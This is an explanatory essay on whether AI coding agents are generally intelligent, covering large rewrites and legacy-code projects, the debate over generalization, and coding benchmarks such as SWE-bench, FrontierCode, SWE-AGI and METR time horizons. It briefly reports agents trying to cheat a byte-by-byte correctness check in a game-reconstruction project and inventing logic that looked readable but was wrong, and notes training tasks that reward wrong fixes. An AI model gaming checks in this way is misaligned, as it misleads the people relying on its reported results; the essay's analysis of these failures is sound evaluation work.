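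Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. Sumner reports that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is better evidence than a test score, because users do things that no test covers. The account comes from people who work for the company that makes Claude and who had free use of a model the public didn't yet have, but the code has been in a widely used product for months.

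Bun was also a favourable case. The old program defined what the new one should do, an extensive test suite checked the new program's behaviour, and the person in charge had written Bun's first line in 2021. Many old codebases have none of these advantages. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes systems whose repositories no longer fully explain how they behave. Osmani warns that agents working unsupervised on such a system may produce something that works but has the wrong design and brittle tests.

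Two other projects from autumn 2026 had no ready-made test suite. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, by the French AI company Mistral, describes moving 40,000 lines of a European energy operator's underground reservoir simulator from Fortran 77, a language from the 1970s, to C++. The program had no tests and no central documentation. Mistral's team built a system that compared the old and new programs' numerical results, used agents to document the code, and had people review the work. Tests therefore don't have to exist beforehand if the old program still runs and someone thinks to compare the new one against it.

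Maurice Heumann, a developer, used Claude and Codex to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 shooting game from the finished program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the first month's code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left other parts out. A reviewing agent missed the errors, partly because it was swayed by comments the other agents had written to justify their changes. Trying to rescue the code took longer than starting again would have. Heumann's team then wrote a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original game, byte by byte. The agents at first tried to cheat this check, but after three months 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched exactly. The team made other changes along the way, so the check may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the agents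 did far better once they had an exact standard to meet, which people had to supply.

### What the agents started with

| Project | Code | What the agents could check against | Source of the design | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | New | Public test suites and GCC | Claude, following Carlini's outline and familiar compilers | Earlier models fell short |
| Cursor's browser | New, plus borrowed libraries | Web standards and reference images | The agents, under instructions that Lin revised | A single-agent attempt, three ways of organizing agents and an early design |
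| OpenAI's product | New | Tests that Codex wrote and feedback from users | The engineers set the main structure | A slow start and weekly clean-ups |
| Bun | Inherited | The Zig version and its tests | Mostly the Zig version | A slow first set-up |
| Fortran simulator | Inherited | The old program's numerical results | Not reported | None reported |
| 2009 game | Inherited as a finished program | The original, byte by byte | The original game | The first month's code |

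Builders report failures mainly when they eventually succeed. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five companies that have recently rewritten large programs or begun to, including GitHub, which moved the software behind its Copilot agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust. We can't infer the success rate from such a list. We would expect about five successes if 50 companies tried and agents succeeded one time in ten, or if six companies tried and agents nearly always succeeded. The compiler is more informative here, because Carlini gave successive models the same project and recorded where each one stopped.

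Cursor's team also used agents on existing code in its own product. Lin reports that agents spent more than three weeks moving the editor from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review when Lin wrote. This is a less impressive demonstration than building a browser, but it is closer to most engineers' work.

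### The reply that people need specifications too

Human engineers also use specifications and old code, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. This gives supporters a good answer to anyone who says that such help makes the agents' achievements hollow. Bun itself began when Sumner translated part of another program, esbuild, line by line from the language Go into Zig. Lattner, who learned from GCC when building Clang, calls it ridiculous to criticize the C compiler for drawing on earlier ones.

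Human engineers also rely on colleagues and instructions. Lopopolo compares the documents OpenAI's team wrote for Codex to what a new employee would need. The arrangement that finally worked for the browser had planners divide up the job and workers do the pieces, and Lin points out that some software teams operate in a similar way. One browser agent borrowed an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished theirs, and Willison says a frustrated engineer on a large team might do the same. If we judge engineers by their results and not by whether they worked alone from first principles, we should judge agents that way too.

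This reply answers the charge of copying, but it is less convincing about who decides what counts as a correct result. A human team includes people who notice that a test is missing, that the instructions are vague or that a month's work has gone wrong. In the projects above, people did most of that. Carlini kept adding tests after seeing new kinds of mistake, Lin rewrote the instructions, and Heumann's team realized that readable code wasn't the same as correct code. The agents did the work of very productive engineers, but not yet all the work of such a team.

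The division of work between people and agents is changing, though. At OpenAI, Codex wrote its own tests and took over most of the reviewing, and all these projects used models that their developers have since replaced. A more convincing demonstration would be to give an agent something like the Fortran simulator, which had no tests and little documentation, with no instruction except to modernize it. If the agent decided on its own to compare the old and new programs' results, and asked the operator which of the old program's quirks to keep, it would be doing the part of the job that people have mostly done so far.

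## The case that coding is a special case, and the case for broad but uneven ability

Many people who accept that agents built a compiler and rewrote Bun still don't think the agents are general. Some argue that coding is a special case because software offers conditions few other jobs share, so success there is weak evidence about other work. If they are right, developers will have to train agents separately for budgeting, hiring and most other office work. Others think agents have a broad but uneven ability, which poor memory, limited context and weak judgement often keep them from using. In that case, better memory and tools should make today's models useful at many of those jobs.

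### What a model can practise

The usual argument that coding is a special case starts from how easily a computer can check it. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, observes that older software automated tasks whose steps people could specify, such as bookkeeping, while AI training automates tasks whose results a machine can verify. To practise a task, he says, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each one. Skills it can't practise have to come from imitation or from generalization, where training on one kind of task happens to help with another.

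Fixing the invoice report meets all three conditions. If an attempt takes five minutes, one copy of the model can make 288 a day, and developers can run thousands of copies. Choosing whom to hire doesn't meet them, because a manager can't go back and try another candidate.

Commercial priorities also matter, because uneven ability depends partly on which skills the labs choose to train, according to a summary of a 2026 talk by Karpathy that MarketNews reposted. These choices can leave gaps even within software. Luu, in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, considers it plausible that labs have trained agents well in formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program is correct, while neglecting ordinary testing because it is less fashionable.

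Software has other advantages. Newport argues in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that almost every recent breakthrough has been in code or mathematics, which have highly structured languages and huge amounts of specialized training data. salsop adds in *Is Claude Code A False Positive?* that programming was an obvious first success for models that learn from text. Mistakes are also easy to undo before release, because a repository keeps earlier versions, but after release they can cause serious problems. A senior engineer told Newport that features written with Claude Code had crashed the company's product twice, and that the boss had threatened dismissal if it happened again.

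People also still supply most of the goals and much of the design. In late 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an engineer who was glad to be rid of tedious debugging but said that "the thinking remains". The division of work has since shifted somewhat toward agents, as OpenAI's million-line product showed.

### How practice could raise coding skill alone

*Arctic-SWE*, a paper from the data company Snowflake, shows how effective practice can be. The researchers rewarded a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, when its bug fixes passed tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. With better training data, it reached 65.0%, and its score on the harder SWE-bench Pro rose from 25.0% to 38.3%. The practice helped with software tasks the model hadn't trained on, but these scores don't measure whether it also got better at anything else.

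Reinforcement learning strengthens choices that tend to come before a reward. Some of these choices are useful almost anywhere, such as checking a result before moving on. Others help only with code, such as recognizing an error message from a popular library. Both kinds earn the same reward if the tests pass, so the score doesn't favour general habits over specific ones.

Suppose a model solves 40% of software tasks and 40% of budgeting tasks before training, and 70% of the software tasks afterwards. If it learned only habits specific to software, it will still solve 40% of the budgeting tasks. If half the improvement came from habits that work equally well in budgeting, it will solve 55%. The coding score is 70% in both cases, but we can measure transfer by dividing the gain outside software by the gain within it, which gives 0 ÷ 30 = 0 in the first case and 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 in the second.

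A related argument is that pre-training on text gives a model moderate ability at many tasks, and reinforcement learning then adds much greater skill at the tasks the model practises. On this view, an agent could be an expert at fixing bugs but mediocre at planning a budget, and more practice at fixing bugs would widen the gap.

The model may also learn habits that succeed in training but fall short of good programming. When Snowflake audited three public sets of training tasks, nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong fix. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved results on tasks outside the training set. Snowflake also fed 13 malformed tool calls to four public training systems, and most of the calls still ran because the software repaired them. A model trained this way can be rewarded despite making mistakes, because the software repairs them.

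Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview that models trained on checkable tasks show plenty of generalization, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Reasoning models are the clearest example. Developers first refined them on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and they turned out to be useful for much else, so at least some skill transfers. But Amodei also said that AI could automate software engineering without generalizing beyond checkable tasks, so by his account success at software wouldn't prove that it had generalized.

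Others expect the rate to be low. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The economist Robin Hanson asks in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or many particular skills. People who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard subjects well, but Hanson bets that an AI with extraordinary skill at mathematics and coding wouldn't learn most other jobs much faster. An earlier prediction also gives reason for caution about using people as a guide to AI. Patel recalls in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, predicted years ago that an AI able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have passed one more benchmark and wouldn't suddenly be able to do everything people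 can. Patel now calls that prediction correct.

Hanson's economic evidence is weaker. Hanson notes that AI has made little progress in most other jobs, and that total pay for programmers hasn't risen as economists would expect if AI made them much more productive. A reader replies that most companies haven't yet been through a full cycle of reviews and hiring since agents became good, and slow adoption would look much the same in wage figures as narrow ability.

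### What Chollet and Marcus think is missing

In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet says that models have more knowledge than any of us but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge" when faced with something new. If he is right, a coding agent does well on a large codebase because most of the code resembles code in the model's training data, and it should do much worse when the hard part is figuring out how an unfamiliar system works. Models' gains on ARC-AGI-3 since the March 2026 interview weaken his claim, although the largest gains depended on a harness. Chollet also said before those gains that even a near-perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level ability, because the benchmark's games require only a few minutes of learning.

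Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gives much of the credit for Claude Code's success to the harness, the software around the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives Claude Code that description but says it succeeds because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with rules written by programmers. He bases this on Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. One component has 3,167 lines and 486 points where the program chooses between paths. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that the leak contained more than 500,000 lines, and that researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop.

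These figures don't show that the rules account for most of the system's ability, because a model stores what it has learned as numbers, which aren't counted as lines of code. When Carlini gave successive Claude models the same compiler project, the older ones fell far short, so a better model made a large difference. Marcus's argument may even support the view that the ability will spread to other kinds of work. Someone who builds such systems for companies writes in Infobae that a harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. If so, much of the harness could be used for accounting as well as programming.

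Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, is more cautious about the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026. He says they could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of automatic proof checking "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI hadn't explained its method or reported how often the system failed, and Marcus thought nobody outside the company could tell which it was.

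### The person who forgets every hour

A thought experiment shows how agents might be generally intelligent and still fail often. A capable engineer sits alone in a dark room, helping someone outside with a difficult problem through text and an occasional screenshot. Every hour or so, the engineer forgets everything about the problem except a rough summary of the conversation. The engineer would retry failed ideas and undo decisions without knowing the reasons for them, but these mistakes wouldn't mean that the engineer lacked general intelligence.

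Coding agents work under similar restrictions, because they lose details in compaction and learn about a project mostly through text. If these restrictions cause most of their failures, the agents are already intelligent enough, and engineers need to give them better memory and perception.

The comparison is too harsh on agents in one respect, because an agent can reload far more after each loss of memory than the engineer could read in an hour. A context window of one million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The agent can also consult the code, the tests and the history of changes, which all survive the loss of memory. Few jobs leave such a complete written record. This may be why agents do so well at software despite their poor memory, and it gives people who think agents have broad ability a reason to agree that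 coding is a favourable case.

The comparison also assumes that the model is generally intelligent, which is what it needs to prove. We know that the engineer is capable because we can picture the same person outside the room, with a normal memory and a record of success, but nobody has seen the model work under equivalent conditions. The comparison therefore shows only that frequent failures are compatible with general intelligence.

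One way to find out is to look at the mistakes an agent makes when all the information it needs is in its context window. If compaction removed the engineer's warning about the tax export, the damage was caused by a memory failure. But if the agent ignored the warning while it was still in context, the cause was something else, perhaps weak judgement, which better memory wouldn't fix.

### Learning on the job

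Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks memory loss is part of a deeper problem, which is that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had started with flaws too, but they noticed small things and improved.

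Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Writing a better prompt or a longer instruction file only improves the notes, and nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

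Models do learn something within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement did not last beyond the session. Claude Code would often reverse an optimization it had worked out with Patel because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for the change. Patel expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of what matters is written down.

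In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replies that these limits affect only people who don't make full use of the tools, and that 100 hours of tinkering isn't much. A better set-up might well have improved the results. But Patel's editors got better without anyone building a system around them, and Patel was complaining about that difference.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied to Patel's post with a more detailed objection. Greenblatt thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could imitate this. AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt thought these were differences of degree and were already shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that AI's software failures in 2025 came more often from confusion than from an inability to learn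 on the job.

Both of Greenblatt's weaknesses matter for generality. An agent that can't tell good work from bad has nothing reliable to learn from, so learning on the job is hardest where there are no automatic checks. And even an agent that learned continually would make a poor employee if it needed a thousand times as many examples as a person, because most jobs don't provide that many.

### Why Patel changed course

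In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because labs mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, which they can measure.

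Eleven days later, Patel (2026) still did not consider AI general. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace Patel's video editor. It also repeated that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. But Patel's view of where narrow skill can lead had changed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate text better and proved useful for almost everything. If AI becomes very good at finding improvements like that, its narrow skill could produce general systems. So even if coding agents are a special case today, they could still help build a general AI.

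Cindy Wu objects that deciding what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. How quickly it learns matters more than whether it can beat the game. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027 but puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Early results from a new test by the research group Epoch AI also count against the shorter end of Patel's forecast. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes from them that it cannot.

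### Four situations that separate the views

An unfamiliar programming language is a good test of how much agents depend on public training data. If they depend on it heavily, their success should drop sharply in a language with no public examples and stay low even when they have the manual. If their ability is broad, they should recover within a session as they read the manual and experiment, then have to relearn the language the next day. Success would show that agents can work without familiar examples, but not that they can work without automatic checks, since a new language still comes with error messages and tests.

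Results from private codebases are less decisive, because both views allow for agents struggling there. A developer who commented on Newport's article had to redo most of the tasks given to Claude Code on complex reinsurance software, including a change that worked for one case and broke all the others. Another commenter used Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project, and the fix passed a strict review after a few adjustments. We can't tell from these two accounts how often such attempts succeed. A more useful experiment would be to write down the project's unwritten rules and have the agent try again. If missing context was the problem, the agent should do much better.

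Work without tests bears directly on Karpathy's argument, because agents that rely on other people's checks should do much worse without them, while a broadly capable agent would build its own. Building checks is a skill in itself, as Luu explains in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, drawing on experience at a chip company. Its engineers trusted their testing so much that they didn't review code by default, and they shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks agents with good testing make a given level of quality easier to reach than ever, yet software quality seems to be getting worse. So developers' usual settings apparently don't lead agents to test well. It would be worth finding out whether agents can test well when asked, and whether they do so unprompted.

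The effect of a better harness is harder to interpret. If an ordinary memory system lets the same model do many new jobs, the model probably failed at them before because it lacked memory, not intelligence. But a harness can also contain part of the answer, like the hand-made one that helped Claude Opus 4.6 only on the game its builders knew. A fair test would finalize the harness before choosing the tasks, so that it couldn't be tailored to them.

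### Specialists who need supervision

A system can be general without being good at everything, just as a tax lawyer who can't repair an engine is still generally intelligent. But the lawyer could learn to repair engines with a few months of instruction, and we call people general partly because they can learn new jobs. A specialized coding agent should also count as general if it can learn another job from ordinary explanations and a modest number of examples, but not if developers have to build thousands of practice tasks first.

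The need for steering is a more serious problem for claims of autonomy. An agent that needs correction every few minutes isn't general in that sense, however many subjects it can handle. Some interventions count against it more than others. A new employee would also have to be told that the tax authority requires UTC, because nobody could work that out from the code. But if a person must repeatedly tell the agent to reread its own plan, the agent has failed to use information it already had.

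| Point of disagreement | Already general | Coding is a special case | Broad but uneven | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside software | Strong with suitable tools | Weak without separate training | Good where memory and context suffice | Results on unfamiliar office work with a standard harness |
| A language with no public examples | Learns it about as fast as an engineer | Stays weak even with the manual | Learns it, then forgets | Success rates over several sessions with the same manual |
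| A messy private codebase | Copes as a new employee would | Struggles even after people explain the rules | Improves greatly once people explain them | The same tasks before and after someone writes the rules down |
| A task without tests | Builds its own checks | Gets much worse | Builds some checks but misjudges what matters | Hidden review of work on matched tasks with and without tests |
| A better harness, same model | Removes most remaining failures | Helps mainly where people build in the answer | Helps across many jobs, but judgement stays weak | A harness fixed before anyone chooses the tasks |
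| Months on one project | Needs less steering over time | Improves only where it can check results | Repeats mistakes until its memory improves | The number and kind of interventions each month |

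## How agents do on tests built from real repositories

Tests built from real repositories can show how often agents fail, because every agent gets the same tasks and failures count towards the score. Most of the projects that supporters cite as evidence of general ability succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate the failure rate. The early tests checked only whether the agent's code ran correctly. Newer ones also check whether a maintainer would accept the code, whether an agent can build a whole system from its specification, or how long a task it can handle.

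### Turning an old bug into a test

A repository test is set up much like the training exercises built from past bugs. If the accounting company had fixed its invoice bug in 2023, a test designer could rewind the code to the day before the fix, give an agent the customer's complaint, and then run tests the agent never saw. The engineers wrote some of these tests for their own fix, so they fail on the old code and should pass after the agent's change. The others cover existing features and should still pass. The agent solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

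Building tasks from past fixes in public projects takes little work, because a script can collect them, and each fix met a real need. But a model may have seen the public answer in training. The engineers also wrote their tests to check their own fix, so the tests can misjudge other solutions. If the tests call a new function by the name the engineers gave it, an agent that chooses a different name will fail, even if its code is good. And if the tests for a time zone fix check only an Auckland invoice, an agent could pass by applying New Zealand time to every customer.

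SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of this kind, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source repositories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs [pull requests] Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that on a sample of 95 tasks, a Claude model from mid-2024 solved 30 and one from late 2025 solved 63. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified.

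OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then audited that test also. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Codex agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

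Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions. Others have misleading instructions, or tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. This makes the 80.3% score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them (10.3 ÷ 30), even if it passed all of the other 70%. Thin tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or memory of the original fix could explain some of those passes. The rise from 23.3% is too large for such flaws to explain easily, but small differences between today's best models on this test mean very little.

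### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. To examine what this leaves out, METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, using five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for more work and gave the main reason.

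Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

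Some changes passed every test but either didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the automatic score overstated what the agent had achieved. The maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards, which a review comment or a better instruction file might have fixed. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

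METR doesn't think the gap between agents' test scores and their scores with maintainers shows a basic limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, though METR helped the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. The models are now more than a year old. Their scores with maintainers seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best of their time. So we can't tell from the study whether better models close the gap.

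### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to rely more on the surrounding code to work out what the maintainer wants.

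Each task comes with a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, a fix for the invoice report that met every blocker and 70% of the criteria by weight would score 0.7, but an otherwise good fix that broke the tax export would score 0.

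Ordinary tests check what the code does, and other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Another tool adapts the tests to the agent's function names, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it uses different names. Before Cognition accepted a task, the task's author tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad code, then wrote a valid alternative solution to check that the grader would accept it.

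In one task, the agent has to write a C++ function that prints warnings, then use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so ordinary tests pass. But if somebody later sends warnings to a different place, only the first line will go there. The maintainer counts this as a blocker, so the change gets zero.

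In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best scores on FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since released version 1.1, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes, and FrontierCode 2.0, which came out on 27 October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it released the model. This score isn't directly comparable with the June scores because the test changed.

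Cognition designed FrontierCode's tasks to be hard, and under the June rules a change that a maintainer would merge could still lose credit for quality, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of an agent's everyday work. Cognition also sells coding agents. It keeps the tasks private, which prevents models from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking its finding that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading tests. Still, FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to the standard that engineers apply to one another's work.

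### Building systems from their specifications

FrontierCode's tasks are changes to existing projects, while *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 22 complete systems. The agents had to use MoonBit, a programming language so new that few public programs use it and models' training data contains little of it. The systems include readers for file formats such as ZIP and HTML, programs that analyze the grammar of Python and C code, and a solver for logic problems. Each needs between 1,000 and 10,000 lines of core code, and the researchers estimate that each would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

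The agent starts with the official specification, 10% of the tests, and a fixed list of functions that the system must provide. It can write more tests and search the web. When the agent submits its work, an evaluator runs the hidden tests and reports whether the work passed. The agent can keep submitting until it passes, and it gets credit for a system only if every hidden test passes.

| Agent's model | Systems completed (of 22) |
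|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 |

All four models completed the six easy systems. The Claude models began to fail on the medium ones, while the GPT models' results dropped sharply on the hard ones. Of six other models tested on the easy systems, most completed two or fewer. Kimi K2.5 passed 92.0% of the tests for these systems but completed only two of them, so a high pass rate doesn't mean that a model completed most of the systems.

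These results, from early 2026, are good evidence against the idea that agents can only reproduce code in languages they were trained on heavily, but weaker evidence that agents can design something new. Programs that read ZIP files or Python code exist in many other languages, so a model may have already learned the design and only need to write it in MoonBit. Lattner had a similar reservation about Claude's C compiler. Every task also has a precise written standard and is graded automatically. People who think coding is a special case say these conditions make agents look better than they are.

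Zhang and colleagues also sorted the agents' actions into categories such as reading code, writing code and debugging. As the codebases grew, reading code became the main bottleneck. The agents had written this code themselves only hours earlier but had to reread it, perhaps because it didn't all fit in the context window. We expect reading to take up even more of the work in an old codebase, where the agent wrote none of the code and some of the reasons behind it were never written down. GPT-5.3-Codex spent a larger share of its effort on debugging than GPT-5.2-Codex, took far fewer actions overall and finished sooner.

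### Measuring ability in human time

Scores of 49% on one test and 86% on another can't be compared, because the tests differ in difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, which is the basis of the time horizon. METR can therefore put GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one scale, even though hardly any single task would usefully test both.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it can't get reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

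p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher a, while b sets how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate, a − b log₂ t is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). At 80%, a − b log₂ t equals ln 4, or about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b), or about 5 if b is 0.6.

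Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. With b at 0.6, the curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks. But the table shows why a headline about week-long tasks can mislead a company that needs agents to succeed nearly every time. The gap between the 50% horizon and horizons at higher success rates can be even larger for real models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b was about 0.4.

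The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to the code, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who had spent five years on the project might need far less time.

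An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This partly matches Agent B in the earlier example, and a company couldn't tell from a task's length alone which group it belonged to.

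### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee calculated in April that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would reach a horizon of one working week sometime in 2027.

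METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new task set includes more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It adds that models did worse where the work called for judgement.

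The exact figures deserve less confidence than the trend. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The estimate was this uncertain because METR had too few hard tasks. According to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the tasks that take people up to four minutes and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Those results show that its horizon is longer than an hour, but measuring how much longer requires tasks hard enough for it to fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

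Longer tasks should help, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks for it. If METR has to estimate how long people would take instead of timing them, any errors in those estimates will cause errors in the time horizon.

The results also depend on how METR analyses them and which tasks it uses. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). When METR re-estimated 14 AI models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, their horizons changed somewhat, but the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).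 These changes are far too small to reverse the overall trend, in which horizons have grown from minutes to days.

### Is a longer task always a harder one?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They took METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. To compare the approaches, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results for those tasks from the rest. Their two statistical models beat the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy.

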